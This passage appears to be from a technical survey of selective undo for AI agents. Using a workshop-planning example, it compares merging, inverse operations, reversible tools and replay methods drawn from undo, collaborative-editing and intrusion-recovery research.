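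| Item | Common ancestor | Corrected branch | Old branch | Result of the merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell B1 | Empty | 21 May | 14 May | Conflict, and the user chooses 21 May |
| Dietary column | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Budget formula | Faulty | Faulty | Correct | Correct |
| Budget file name | Old name | Old name | New name | New name |
| Agenda | Absent | Absent | Headed 14 May | Headed 14 May |

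All three independent steps survive, but the agenda comes back with the wrong date. The merge program reports no conflict because only one branch contains an agenda. The booking and the email have not changed, so all three dependent steps still have the wrong date. The result is the same as if the user had done nothing, except that B1 is now correct, and they could have fixed B1 by typing over it.

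The user also has to enter the correction, 21 May, before merging. Undoing a step by returning to the common ancestor leaves no change for the merge program to compare. If the user merges first, B1 is empty on the corrected branch, as it was in the ancestor, so the program treats the cell as unchanged on that side and takes 14 May from the old branch. This restores the bad step, again without reporting a conflict.

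Results also depend on how finely the program compares files. If the sheet is plain text with one row per line, adding a column changes every line, including the one with the date. A line-by-line merge then reports a conflict on that line, and the user has to combine the date and the new column by hand. If the sheet is an Excel workbook, an ordinary text merge cannot combine the two versions, so the user has to choose between a sheet with the right date and one with the dietary column.

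### When a clean merge has the wrong meaning

This is a well-known problem in programming. If one branch renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name, the changes are on different lines and merge without conflict, but the program no longer works. A compiler or a test will often catch this mistake in code, but no comparable tool checks whether an agenda agrees with a spreadsheet.

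The user could search the merged files for "14 May". This would find the agenda heading but miss anything that depends on the date without containing it, such as the name of a room that is free on 14 May but not on 21 May.

Wang and Zheng list merging by meaning as future work for BranchFS, after simpler merges of files that only one branch has changed. The simpler kind would bring back the wrong agenda in the same way. Merging by meaning would require a record that the agenda's date came from B1, and neither file contains one.

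A safer method is to copy only steps 3, 5 and 8 to the corrected branch. This keeps all three independent steps and leaves the wrong date only in the booking and the email, although the agent has to write the agenda again. The method works best if the software saved each step separately. If it saved only the final state of a long turn, the user has to inspect the files and pick out the good changes.

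Someone also has to know that the agenda used the wrong date and the budget did not. Going back to an earlier point discards all the later work, so nobody needs to know this until the user tries to recover some of it. Branching makes some wrong choices easier to correct. If the user forgets to copy the budget correction, they can still fetch it from the old branch, but if they copy the agenda by mistake, somebody may read the wrong date before anyone notices. When it is unclear whether a step depended on the original mistake, it is therefore better to leave that step on the old branch until someone has checked it.

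## Reversing one step and leaving the later ones in place

The inverse model cancels the bad step by adding an operation to the end of the history instead of going back to an earlier point, so nobody has to copy the later steps from another branch or run them again.

Berlage (1994), in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, proposed a way to undo one old command in a graphical program while keeping the later ones. The program uses only that command and the current state, not the history in between. It reverses the command only if the result would be meaningful, which is hard to decide. Berlage argues that this kind of undo is more natural for users.

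### A circle with a radius it never had

Prakash and Knister use a circle of radius 6 to show what can go wrong. One command doubles the radius to 12, and a later command sets it to 4. The inverse of doubling is halving, and the inverse of "set to 4" is "restore 12". If the user undoes the doubling by running its inverse, the program halves 4 and gives the circle a radius of 2, which it never had before.

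If the user now undoes the other command, the radius becomes 12. If the user had undone the two commands in the opposite order, the program would have restored 12 and then halved it to 6, the original size. So the result of undoing both commands depends on the order.

Saving the old value instead of computing an inverse gives a different result. *Reusable Hierarchical Command Objects* (Myers and Kosbie, 1996) describes how Amulet, a toolkit for building graphical programs, does this with command objects. Each one records what the command changed, the old value and the new value. Selective undo then restores the old value, whatever the current one is. If a command turned a shape from blue to yellow and somebody has since made it red, undoing the command makes it blue. Myers and Kosbie took this rule from Berlage's system, Gina. Under this rule, undoing the doubling would return the circle's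 radius to 6, but it would also erase the later decision to make it 4.

The same thing could happen to a correction. Suppose the workshop user types 21 May over the wrong date and later asks the tool to undo step 2, perhaps having forgotten the correction. Under Amulet's rule, the tool would empty the cell, removing the right date. Amulet adds each selective undo to the history as a new command, so the user could undo it and recover the date, but only if they noticed the date was missing.

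Amulet greys out the undo button when the object a command changed no longer exists. This check detects that a shape was deleted, but not that somebody later changed it for good reason. Myers and Kosbie left text editing for future work because later edits can move the place a command refers to.

### Moving the operation to the end of the history

Prakash and Knister's method deals with both later changes and shifted positions. Any program that uses it has to supply three functions:

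- Conflict(A, B) is true if A and B, run one after the other, cannot trade places.
- Transpose(A, B) takes two operations that don't conflict and returns a pair (B′, A′), which does the same work in the opposite order.
- Inverse(A) returns A⁻¹.

Write S for the state before A, and S ∘ A for the state after running A on it. If Transpose(A, B) = (B′, A′), two properties matter most:

1. S ∘ A ∘ B = S ∘ B′ ∘ A′, so the swap does not change the final state.
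2. B′ is the operation that would have run instead of B if A had never run.

Swapping B′ and A′ must also give back A and B, and swapping two operations must not affect how an earlier operation moves past the pair. An operation that does nothing must swap with any other operation without altering it. An operation followed by its inverse must leave the state unchanged, and the pair must behave like an operation that does nothing when another operation moves past it.

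Prakash and Knister illustrate the swap with the text "abcd". One user runs InsChar(4, x), which inserts x at position 4 and gives "abcxd". Another user then runs InsChar(1, y), which gives "yabcxd". If the user who inserted x wants to undo that, running the plain inverse, DelChar(4), would delete c, because y has pushed everything one place to the right. Transpose takes this shift into account:

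Transpose(InsChar(4, x), InsChar(1, y)) = (InsChar(1, y), InsChar(5, x))

The insertion of x is now the newest operation, in the form InsChar(5, x). Its inverse is DelChar(5), which deletes x and leaves "yabcd".

Cells in an agent's spreadsheet can shift in the same way. If the agent had inserted the dietary column left of the date at step 3, the date would be in C1, and a tool that reversed step 2 by clearing B1 would erase the new column's heading.

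To undo A when the history is A B C, the program does the following:

1. It copies the history from A onwards, so that the real list stays as it is.
2. It checks whether A conflicts with B. If not, it swaps them, giving B′ A′ C.
3. It checks whether A′ conflicts with C. If not, it swaps them, giving B′ C′ A″.
4. It runs the inverse of A″ and adds it to the real history, which becomes A B C A″⁻¹.

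If there is a conflict at any point, the program refuses the undo and names the operation that stands in the way.

This simple version sometimes refuses an undo it should allow. Suppose A conflicts with B and there are no other conflicts. The user undoes B, which makes the history A B C B′⁻¹. When the user then tries to undo A, the program stops at B, although B no longer has any effect. In the full version, the program keeps a pointer from each undone operation to the operation that undid it. When A reaches B, the program follows the pointer, moves B past C in the copied list until B is next to its inverse, and deletes both. That leaves A C′, and A can now move to the end. If B conflicts with an operation before its inverse, the user must already have undone that operation, so the program first removes that operation and its inverse.

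For the circle, the program does not undo the doubling, because Prakash and Knister treat any two operations on the same circle as conflicting. The properties above rule out undoing the doubling and leaving the radius at 4, even though the later command would have set it to 4 anyway. To get that result, the swap would have to turn the doubling into an operation that does nothing, and swapping back could never recover the doubling.

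### What the proof guarantees and what it assumes

Prakash and Knister prove that if the three functions have the required properties, a successful undo is always correct. This means the program could swap neighbouring operations in the resulting history, and delete operations that sit next to their inverses, until it reached the history that would have resulted if the undone operations had never run. If a user can undo two operations in either order, the order doesn't affect the result, unlike in the circle example. The program can also discard old entries from the start of the list without affecting its ability to undo the rest.

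The time needed to undo an operation depends on *n*, the number of operations after it. In the worst case it grows with the square of *n*, or O(*n*²), because removing pairs nested inside other pairs takes many swaps. It falls to O(*n*) when operations trade places unchanged, so that Transpose(A, B) is just (B, A), because the program can then delete all the cancelled pairs in one pass. This is usually possible in graphics editors, which can refer to a circle by an identifier, but difficult in text editors, which refer to text by its position. The difference can be noticeable in an editor that logs every keystroke, but either time is negligible for an agent that has taken a few dozen steps.

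The second property, which concerns what would have run instead of B, is the weak point for agents. In a text editor, that is nearly always the same edit at a slightly different position. But an agent that had never entered 14 May might have found 21 May in the user's request and written that in the agenda, asked the user, or left the agenda heading without a date. No function that only compares two log entries can determine which. Prakash and Knister acknowledge that nobody can formally verify the second property, even for text, because it depends on how users see their edits.

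### Too many refusals or the wrong text

Prakash and Knister built the method into DistEdit, their toolkit for multi-user editors, and found that the choice of Conflict function mattered a great deal. Their first version treated two operations as conflicting if they affected the same or neighbouring characters. This was safe but annoying. Suppose Ann deletes a run of characters one at a time and Bob then types something just after the gap. Ann can't undo the last deletion, because Bob typed next to it. She can't undo the others either, because each deletion conflicts with the one after it.

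Even people working alone ran into this problem. DistEdit has a command that undoes only the changes in a selected region. If a user deleted a paragraph, typed a few characters at the start of the next one, and then selected the place where the deleted paragraph had been to restore it, the command failed.

Prakash and Knister therefore relaxed the rule so that neighbouring deletions no longer conflicted. Suppose a user deletes b and then c from "abcd". Undoing the deletion of c worked, but the deletion of b then conflicted with the restored c and could not be undone, so even ordinary undo in reverse order failed. When they relaxed the rule further, so that no neighbouring operations conflicted, the undo ran but sometimes produced "acbd". Changing how the swap adjusted positions fixed the order of undoing that had failed but broke the one that had worked. Both definitions of the swap preserved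 the final state, but they broke other properties that the proof needs.

DistEdit avoids most of these conflicts by giving every insertion and deletion a locator, a label for the exact point where it happened. Locators have an order even when two of them lie between the same two characters, so the program can put restored characters back in the right order. Some conflicts remain, for example when one user creates a piece of text and another changes it. DistEdit then reports the conflict, skips that operation and lets the user go on to the next older one. Prakash and Knister also considered offering to undo the conflicting operations (cascading undo), but left the design of such an interface open.

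These reports come from experience with one toolkit, not from measurements, but the dilemma is general. A rule that detects too many conflicts blocks undos that users reasonably expect to work, but if it detects too few, an undo can damage the document without any error message.

### Should an undo ever be forbidden?

Prakash and Knister discuss a case much like the workshop. One user changes the abstract of a paper, and another reads the new abstract and edits a different part of the paper because of it. Should the program let the first user undo the change to the abstract?

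Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving undo attention*, came to see undo as a user's intention that the system should support, rather than as a command to implement. Prakash and Knister report the design principle that follows from this, which is that a system should not stop users from undoing something if they could achieve the same effect by ordinary editing. The user could retype the old abstract, so refusing the undo doesn't protect the rest of the paper and only makes the user type more. Prakash and Knister say their experience with DistEdit supports the principle.

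The argument against refusing the undo is strong, but it doesn't apply to warning the user. The user may not know that somebody relied on the abstract, and wouldn't find out by retyping it by hand. In a shared paper, the co-author who read the abstract may notice the change and speak up, but an agent that has finished its task won't notice unless somebody starts it again.

Dix also writes that formal analysis of undo with several users confirmed that some nasty cases will always remain, and that design should therefore focus on helping users carry out their own undo actions. An agent's log could show the user which steps read cell B1 and leave the decision to them.

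### Newer editors still disagree about later changes

Selective undo has been slow to reach everyday software. *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor* (Yu, 2016) reports that nearly three decades of research had not produced practical support for it in collaborative editing, and describes adding it to a collaborative version of Emacs. Even ordinary undo needs careful definition when several people edit at once. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (Stewen, 2024) surveys how mainstream collaboration software handles undo and presents an undo and redo algorithm for registers, one of the simplest shared data structures. A register holds a single value or, after simultaneous edits, several competing ones.

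Edwards and Petricek (2025) take the idea further in Baseline, a research system for structured data such as lists, records and tables. Every field and list item in Baseline has a permanent identifier, so an operation still applies to the right item after others have moved. Baseline can also adjust an operation to fit a later change in the data's structure. Suppose a user changes the person assigned to a task from Jack to Jill, and later turns that field into a list so that a task can have several people. To undo only the first change, Baseline converts its inverse from "write Jack in this field" to "write Jack in the first item of this list".

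To undo an old operation, Baseline computes the operation's inverse, adjusts it to account for everything that has happened since, and applies the result to the current document. If the inverse and a later operation conflict over the same place, the later operation takes precedence, so the undo has no effect on a value that somebody has already overwritten.

There are now four different answers for the circle that somebody doubled and then set to 4:

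| Rule for undoing the doubling | Radius afterwards | What happens to the later change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the computed inverse | 2 | Distorted |
| Put back the saved old value, as in Amulet | 6 | Lost |
| Refuse on conflict, as in Prakash and Knister's method | 4 | Kept, and the user gets a message |
| Let later writes win, as in Baseline | 4 | Kept |

Letting later writes win is the most convenient rule when the later value is unrelated to the mistake. If the user has already typed 21 May into B1, undoing step 2 rightly leaves it alone. But if the agent had instead reformatted "14 May" in B1 as "14/05" to match the other dates in the sheet, the later write would still win and the wrong date would stay in the cell. Refusing the undo is better in this case, because the user at least learns that it didn't work.

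Edwards and Petricek call Baseline's rules "worryingly complex and still incomplete" and say there is no objective test of whether a rule preserves what an operation was meant to do. Writing such rules for every pair of an agent's tools would be much harder, because tools such as a spreadsheet, a shell and a venue's booking site are far less uniform than Baseline's operations.

### What an agent's tools would have to supply

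Prakash and Knister's three functions become requirements for each tool an agent uses. To provide an inverse, the tool has to save whatever it is about to overwrite. To detect conflicts, it has to report what each call read and changed. Swapping is easy if the tool refers to things by stable names, because the calls can then be reordered without changing them, but a tool that refers to "row 7" or "line 40" has to adjust those numbers when earlier steps are removed.

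The tools in *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) meet the first two requirements, although they were designed for a different purpose. CoAgent coordinates several agents that work on the same system at the same time. It fixes an order for the agents in advance, lets them all run at once, and makes the result match what they would have produced one after another. If a change arrives late, CoAgent has to undo the changes that should have come after it, so each tool that changes something needs a way to reverse the change.

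Every such tool has three parts:

- *Prepare* runs just before the change and saves everything that a reversal will need.
- *Exec* makes the change.
- *Reverse* is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state.

Lyu and colleagues use a command that deletes a whole database to explain why the prepare part runs first. Once the command has run, nothing is left from which to reconstruct the contents, so the prepare part copies the database's structure and rows beforehand. Some tool calls, such as those that send external email or make a payment, cannot be reversed. CoAgent holds these back until every agent ordered before the caller has finished.

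Each tool also declares its footprint, the set of things it reads and the set of things it changes. If R(a) is what call *a* reads and W(a) is what it changes, calls *a* and *b* conflict when

W(a) ∩ (R(b) ∪ W(b)) ≠ ∅ or W(b) ∩ (R(a) ∪ W(a)) ≠ ∅

Two calls conflict if one of them changes something that the other reads or changes, so two calls that only read the same thing don't conflict.

Reads have to count as dependencies because a fault can pass between agents that never change the same thing. In one test case, software on a cluster of machines was running from a faulty image (a packaged copy of a program). One agent had to find and repair every affected service. Another had to create a trial copy of one service, and it read the image's name before the repair. Without coordination, both agents reported success, but the trial copy still used the faulty image. With CoAgent, the second agent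 received a notice that the image had changed, checked it, and corrected the one field that depended on it. The correction came 6.4 seconds after the repair, compared with about 29 seconds under a standard method that made the agent start again.

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks chosen to interfere with each other, with ten trials of each pair. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another and came within 5% of that method's correctness. Agents without coordination got 13% of the trials right. In the five of the 100 trials where CoAgent fell short, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

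Few systems come with tools like these, so CoAgent includes a separate agent, the ToolSmith, that writes them on request. The ToolSmith is allowed to inspect the system but not change it. Lyu and colleagues started it with an empty tool library and gave CoAgent 71 tasks on operating and repairing cluster software. By the end, the ToolSmith had written 25 tools, including 12 that made changes, each with a reverse that could run. CoAgent completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with only a command line. CoAgent also took 20% less time and cost 14% less.

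Those results suggest that writing reversible tools is practical, at least for systems where most changes are to settings with a clear earlier value. Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher success rate mainly to the tool library, which worked like a checklist of things to inspect, and the results don't show that undo improved it. The test also counted completed tasks rather than comparing the state before each change with the state after its reversal.

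CoAgent deletes the saved material once an agent's session is committed. For users to rely on such tools to undo an old step, they would have to keep that material at least until the user has reviewed the work.

Each tool must also save only the data it is about to change. CoAgent's reverse scripts don't have to allow for later changes because CoAgent, like L3M, reverses changes from the newest backwards. Here the later steps stay in place, so if the prepare part of step 2 saved a copy of the whole attendee sheet, reversing step 2 would restore that copy and delete the dietary column. The prepare part has to save only cell B1, and the reverse script should check that B1 still contains 14 May before clearing it.

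### Undoing step 2 of the workshop

Suppose the agent's tools did all this and the user asks to undo step 2. No later step changed B1, so if only changes count as conflicts, the program can move step 2 past all six later steps and then run its inverse, which empties the cell.

The results of all three independent steps (the dietary column, the corrected formula and the new file name) are still in place, and the agent didn't have to redo anything. But the room booking, the agenda and the email all still have the wrong date. Both scores are the same as for doing nothing, and the only difference is that B1 is now empty.

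Swapping step 2 with step 6 satisfies Prakash and Knister's property about the final state, because entering the date and writing the agenda produce the same files in either order. It fails their property about what would have happened otherwise, because the agent would not have put 14 May in the heading if it had never chosen that date. Their earlier paper, *Undoing Actions in Collaborative Work*, defined a conflict differently, as a case where the later operation depends on the earlier one and is not meaningful without it. The two definitions agree for edits to a circle but not for the agenda, where the older one gives the more useful answer.

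Counting reads brings the program closer to that older definition. The table shows which later steps would conflict with step 2 under three rules, assuming the agent read cell B1 every time it needed the date and at no other time.

| Later step | Only changes to B1 count | Reads of B1 count too | Any use of the attendee sheet counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. Dietary column | No conflict | No conflict | Conflict |
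| 4. Room booking | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| 5. Budget formula | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict |
| 6. Agenda | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| 7. Email | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| 8. Budget file name | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict |

With reads of B1 included, the program moves step 2 past step 3 and stops at step 4. It tells the user that the room booking used the date, instead of quietly emptying the cell. Nothing has changed yet, so the two scores don't improve, but the user now knows that there is more to fix than one cell.

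If the log records only whole files, the program stops at step 3 and reports the dietary column as a conflict, although that column has nothing to do with the date. DistEdit has the same problem with neighbouring characters. An agent can cause this false alarm even when the log records individual cells, because agents tend to read far more than they need. If the agent read the whole sheet before adding the column, the log would show that step 3 read B1.

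The program can also make the opposite error and miss a dependency. If the agent took the date from its context instead of reading B1 again, no later step has B1 in its footprint, so the program empties the cell without a warning, as it would if it ignored reads. One recorded read of B1 is enough to trigger a warning, but the program can list everything that needs fixing only if every read was recorded.

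A strict refusal can also block an undo permanently. Under Prakash and Knister's rules, the user has to undo the conflicting steps before step 2. The email used both the date and the room, so the user would have to undo it before the booking. But nobody can unsend an email, so the program would never undo step 2, even though the user can still edit B1 by hand. Abowd and Dix argue against this kind of restriction. The program should therefore warn the user about the conflict and let them override it. It should list the steps that read the date, offer to clear B1 anyway, and keep the booking, the agenda and the email on a list of things still to correct.

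## Running the later steps again without the bad one

The script model reruns the history without the bad step, which should produce the state that would have existed if that step had never happened. The inverse model leaves a list of things to correct, but a rerun can correct them along the way because each later step works from the right data.

Prakash and Knister's circle starts with a radius of 6. One command doubles the radius, and a later one sets it to 4. Rerunning the history without the doubling gives 4, with no inverse to compute and no conflict to report. If the commands came in the other order, the first would set the radius to 4 and the second would double it to 8. Rerunning the history without the first command would then give 12, because the doubling would apply to the original 6. Restoring the value saved before the first command would give 6 and lose the doubling.

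### Three lists of commands

Archer, Conway and Schneider set out the script model in 1984. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, in *Reflections on Undo*, call it one of the most influential models of undo and explain it with three lists. The user history records everything the user does, including each undo. The active script contains only the commands that count towards the current state. The pending script holds undone commands that the user can still redo. Their example is a user who types two words, undoes the second and then redoes it:

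| Latest action | User history | Active script | Pending script | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type "hi" | type(hi) | type(hi) | Empty | hi |
| Type "everybody" | type(hi), type(everybody) | type(hi), type(everybody) | Empty | hi everybody |
| Undo | type(hi), type(everybody), undo | type(hi) | type(everybody) | hi |
| Redo | type(hi), type(everybody), undo, redo | type(hi), type(everybody) | Empty | hi everybody |

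The text is always the result of running the active script from the beginning. An editor doesn't have to store these lists, because the model describes how undo behaves, not how to program it.

Mancini and Dix's example is linear, so undo takes commands off the end of the active script. Selective undo takes one out of the middle. If the active script is A B C D and the starting state is S, undoing B gives

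S ∘ A ∘ C ∘ D

In the example, removing "type(hi)" leaves the text "everybody". The user history still contains all the actions, so an agent's log can stay complete for auditing while a separate active script lists the steps still in effect.

Rerunning does not remove every conflict. *Non-Linear Editor for Text-Based Screencast* (Park, Park and Oh, 2017) describes an editor for programming lessons recorded as insertions and deletions. A teacher can go back and replace "brown fox" with "black crow", and the editor recalculates the positions of all the later edits. But if a later edit falls inside the text the teacher wants to change, there may be two valid results. The editor then refuses the change.

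### Rewind, repair and replay for an email server

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, applied the idea to a whole email server. Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter incorrectly and the server loses good mail for two days. Restoring a backup fixes the filter but also loses everything else that happened in those two days. Their system has three stages:

1. Rewind restores everything on the server's disks, including the operating system, to a point before the mistake.
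2. Repair lets the administrator change anything, from one setting to the entire mail program.
3. Replay runs the users' recorded actions again on the repaired server.

A separate program in front of the mail server records each request before the server handles it, so a faulty server cannot damage the record. Brown and Patterson call these records verbs, and their system has 13 kinds. A verb stores what the user wanted rather than what the server did. For a deletion, it stores the request to delete and a permanent identifier for the message, because the server's own message numbers change whenever somebody adds or removes mail.

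Replay can change things that people have already seen. For example, the corrected spam filter may remove a message that somebody read yesterday. The system keeps a fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with what the replay produces. If a message has changed or disappeared, the system puts an apology and an explanation in the user's mailbox. It ignores messages that appear for the first time, since the repair is usually meant to produce them.

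A user may also have acted on what they read. If somebody deleted a message because of its contents and the repair changes those contents, the reason for deleting it may be gone. The system then "squashes" the deletion, meaning it cancels it, tells the user and leaves the decision to them. Usually the system does this only for actions that destroy or overwrite something, so users don't have to reconsider everything they did.

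Replaying failed actions can also cause problems. If a user tried to create a folder with an illegal name, saw an error and chose another name, a replay on a more permissive server would create both folders. The system therefore doesn't replay a failed request if the user saw it fail. The same problem can arise when replaying an agent's log. Suppose the venue refused the agent's first choice of room for 14 May and the agent booked another. If both rooms are free on 21 May, a replay with the new date could book both.

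Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated load of 10,000 users. The system added 62 milliseconds to the shortest mail delivery and 484 milliseconds to the median session in which a user read mail. The log grew by an estimated 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, so a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of history for all 10,000. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes, or eight seconds if the administrator gave up the ability to undo the rewind. Replay ran at 8.8 verbs a second, only about 1.3 times the rate at which they had originally arrived, mainly because the system opened a new connection for each verb. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether the system helped real administrators.

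### Retro reruns only the affected actions

Replaying two days of email for every user is wasteful if the mistake affected only a few. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, which repairs a Linux computer after a break-in by rerunning only what the attack affected.

In the paper's main example, an attacker called Eve adds an account for herself to the password file and alters a script that people use to produce documents. The administrator later adds an account for Alice, who logs in and works normally. Restoring the old password file would delete Alice's account along with Eve's.

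While the computer runs, Retro saves periodic snapshots of the files and records which program read or wrote what, with the arguments and results. Kim and colleagues call this record an action history graph. To repair the computer, Retro does the following:

1. It restores whatever the bad action changed and replaces that action with one that does nothing.
2. It finds the next recorded action that read or wrote something under repair.
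3. It compares that action's inputs with the original ones. If they are equivalent and the action's outputs don't need rebuilding, Retro skips it.
4. Otherwise, it restores the files the action used to their earlier state and runs the action again.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no affected actions are left.

The comparison in step 3 stops the repair from spreading across the whole computer. Alice's login program read the password file that Eve had changed, but it needed only Alice's entry. Retro reruns the small function that looks up the entry, gets the same answer as before, and leaves the rest of her login alone. The repair involved 58 processes and 75 files with this comparison, and 513 processes and 300 files without it.

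Retro cannot take back what has left the computer. If a rerun shows different text from what a user originally saw, Retro emails that user the difference. If the rerun produces different network traffic, Retro prompts the administrator to ignore the change, send the new traffic or handle it manually.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks, and it repaired the files without losing legitimate changes. Six repairs needed no help, two needed the administrator to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed somebody to redo work by hand. One of the last two involved a tampered login program, so the administrator would have had to redo every remote session since the attack. Kim and colleagues concede that this would not be practical on a real system.

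Retro's recording slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. It slowed programs that constantly read and write files by 89–127% and produced 100–150 GB of logs a day. Repairs were quick when the attack affected little. One small repair took 0.3 seconds on its own and 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times as large. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype that extends the method to attacks that spread between computers.

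Even ordinary programs can produce different results when rerun. When Retro removed Eve's account and reran the command that created Alice's, the command gave Alice a different user number, which would have forced Retro to rerun everything Alice had done. Kim and colleagues solved this by making the rerun try her original number first. An agent could cause a similar problem if it chose a new name for the budget file during the rerun, which would break any links to the old one.

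### When a language model chose the later steps

Retro's comparison works because most programs read a limited amount of data, and Retro can check whether that data has changed. But a language model reads its whole context before each step. Once the agent has entered 14 May in B1, that tool call is in the context for every later decision, including the decision to add a dietary column. If step 2 changes, the input to every later model call changes, so a strict version of Retro's comparison would require running all of them again.

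Software can rerun an agent's later steps either by replaying the recorded tool calls or by prompting the model to choose the steps again.

Replaying recorded calls is fast and needs no model, but it repeats the arguments that came from the mistake. The logged booking request contains "14 May", so sending it again will not book a room for 21 May, whatever B1 contains. Brown and Patterson avoided this by recording what the user wanted. The equivalent here would be a log entry such as "book a room for the date in B1". Some of an agent's calls already work this way. For example, if the agent wrote a short program that reads B1 and puts the date in the agenda, replaying that call would produce the right heading.

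*FullStack-Agent* (2026) adapts a recorded coding session to a new project folder by repeating the calls that change files and running afresh the calls that only inspect them. It puts the new results in the record. This keeps the record accurate about what the files contain, but it wouldn't correct the workshop booking. If the agent had looked up B1 in a separate call before booking, the new record would show it reading 21 May and then booking a room for 14 May.

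Asking the model again can correct the arguments, but it may also change steps that were fine. Rerunning an agent rarely reproduces what it did before, according to *Chronicle* (2026), which presents a testing tool for agents. The model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The tools may also read data that has since changed.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three systems in which several agents work together on web tasks, then ran the tasks again at temperature zero. When they restarted the whole task, the same failure came back in 68% of the runs. When they fed the agents the recorded responses up to a chosen point and let the models continue from there, it came back in 81%, so about a fifth of the runs went differently even with an identical beginning.

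A different result was usually not a better one. The best of three methods that restarted the whole task repaired only 6.9% of the failures, even with up to three attempts each. A method that replayed the run up to a suspicious step and gave the model specific advice there repaired 20.2% in one attempt. For the workshop user, this favours entering the right date explicitly over just running step 2 again.

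These results also undermine the main promise of the script model. In an editor, anyone can compute the state without operation B by running the remaining commands. But without B, an agent might have chosen different commands, which is also a problem for Prakash and Knister's swap. A rerun gives only one estimate of those commands. If the rerun has no dietary column, the column may have depended on the wrong date in some obscure way, or the model may just not have added it this time. Several reruns in a sandbox would give a better estimate, since a step that appears in all of them probably didn't depend on chance, but each one takes as much computation as the first.

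### Selective replay to make an agent forget

In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) give an exact version of the script model for an agent's internal state. They want an agent to be able to forget something it should not have read, such as a home address whose owner has withdrawn consent or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and end up as if it had never seen the item. They call this execution-state unlearning.

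Let R_t be the agent's state after step t, including its context and unfinished plans, and let o_t be what it receives from outside at that step. Then

R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t)

where F covers both the model and the software around it. Suppose the unwanted item z first arrives at step τ and the session has reached step T. Everything before step τ is the same whether or not z arrives later, so the software can reuse it. Everything from step τ onwards may contain traces of z, because each model call reads the whole state. Unless the software can tell which parts of the context a call actually used, it can't certify any later output as clean.

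The algorithm, which Yao and colleagues call Provenance-Guided Selective Replay, follows from this:

1. Use a record of where each piece of data came from to find step τ.
2. Restore the latest checkpoint from before step τ.
3. Go through the later steps in order, removing z from what the agent receives and keeping everything else.
4. Let the model produce its replies, summaries and plans again.

During the replay, tools with real effects run only in simulation, and the software matches their call identifiers so that no real effect happens twice.

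Yao and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the state the agent would have had without z, under three assumptions. The model must be deterministic or use the same random choices each time. Apart from z, the agent must receive the same outside inputs as before. No step from τ onwards may have had a lasting effect on the outside world. They also prove that every exact method needs at least T − τ + 1 state transitions in the worst case, which is the number the algorithm uses. Restarting from the beginning takes T. With eight steps and a mistake at step 2, the replay needs seven transitions instead of eight. The saving is large only when the unwanted item arrives late in a long session.

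In the tests, 280 episodes adapted from three existing benchmarks each continued for 12 turns after the unwanted item arrived, and half of those turns were unrelated to it. Selective replay never revealed the item and recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full restart and 202 for a restart that reused the model's stored calculations for the unchanged beginning. Selective replay recomputed fewer tokens than the second kind of restart because the test software was given information about which later turns were independent of the item, so it could copy their text instead of having the model write it again. A real log would have to supply that information.

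Simpler methods did much worse. Deleting the item from the agent's long-term memory had no measurable effect, because the item remained in the current session. In another test, the agent had to choose between two similar providers after a user withdrew an objection to one of them. After selective replay, agents avoided that provider 32% of the time, the same rate as agents that had never seen the objection. The rate was 80% when the software removed only the original message and kept the agent's own summaries. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran on a computer that the researchers controlled, where it is easier to keep the random choices the same between runs than with a commercial service.

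Two of the three assumptions do not hold for the workshop. The booking and the email had lasting outside effects, and the venue's reply would have been different because it confirmed a room for 14 May. Yao and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. For example, their method does not cover messages a person would have written differently.

Their problem also differs in that the bad information comes from outside, so removing it removes the cause. In the workshop, the user asked for 21 May, but the agent itself entered 14 May. If the model were deterministic, restoring the state before step 2 and running the agent again would produce 14 May again, so somebody would have to put the correct date into the replay.

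### The workshop with step 2 corrected

Suppose the software restores the local files to their state just before step 2 and enters 21 May in B1. The table shows what happens next if the software repeats the recorded calls exactly, and what probably happens if the model chooses the steps again.

| Step | Replaying the recorded calls | Asking the model again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2. Date in B1 | 21 May, entered as a correction | 21 May, entered as a correction |
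| 3. Dietary column | Back as it was | Probably back, perhaps with another heading |
| 4. Room booking | A second request for 14 May | A new booking for 21 May, beside the old one |
| 5. Budget formula | Corrected as before | Corrected if the agent notices the fault again |
| 6. Agenda | Headed 14 May | Headed 21 May |
| 7. Email | A second email with 14 May | A second email, with 21 May |
| 8. Budget file name | The same new name | Possibly a different name |

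Replaying the recorded calls keeps all three independent steps but leaves all three dependent steps with the wrong date. This scores the same as doing nothing, and the real result is worse if the venue accepts a duplicate booking and 12 people get the same wrong email twice. The software could prevent the duplicates by blocking calls that reach the outside world, but the original booking and email would stay as they were.

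Asking the model again corrects the agenda and, if the model makes the same choices, should keep all three independent steps. But the old booking still stands and a second email goes out, as after a checkpoint restore. That email will probably be an ordinary invitation rather than a correction, because the restored context doesn't mention the first email. Two dependent steps therefore still have the wrong date.

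The rule that Yao and colleagues use for outside effects doesn't solve this. If the software only simulates the booking and the email, nobody gets a second email, but no room is booked for 21 May and nobody learns the right date. Brown and Patterson's approach fits better. Software that compared the new email with the one already sent would detect the changed date and could prompt the agent to write a correction instead of an invitation. It would need the old log for this comparison, even though the agent is working from the new history.

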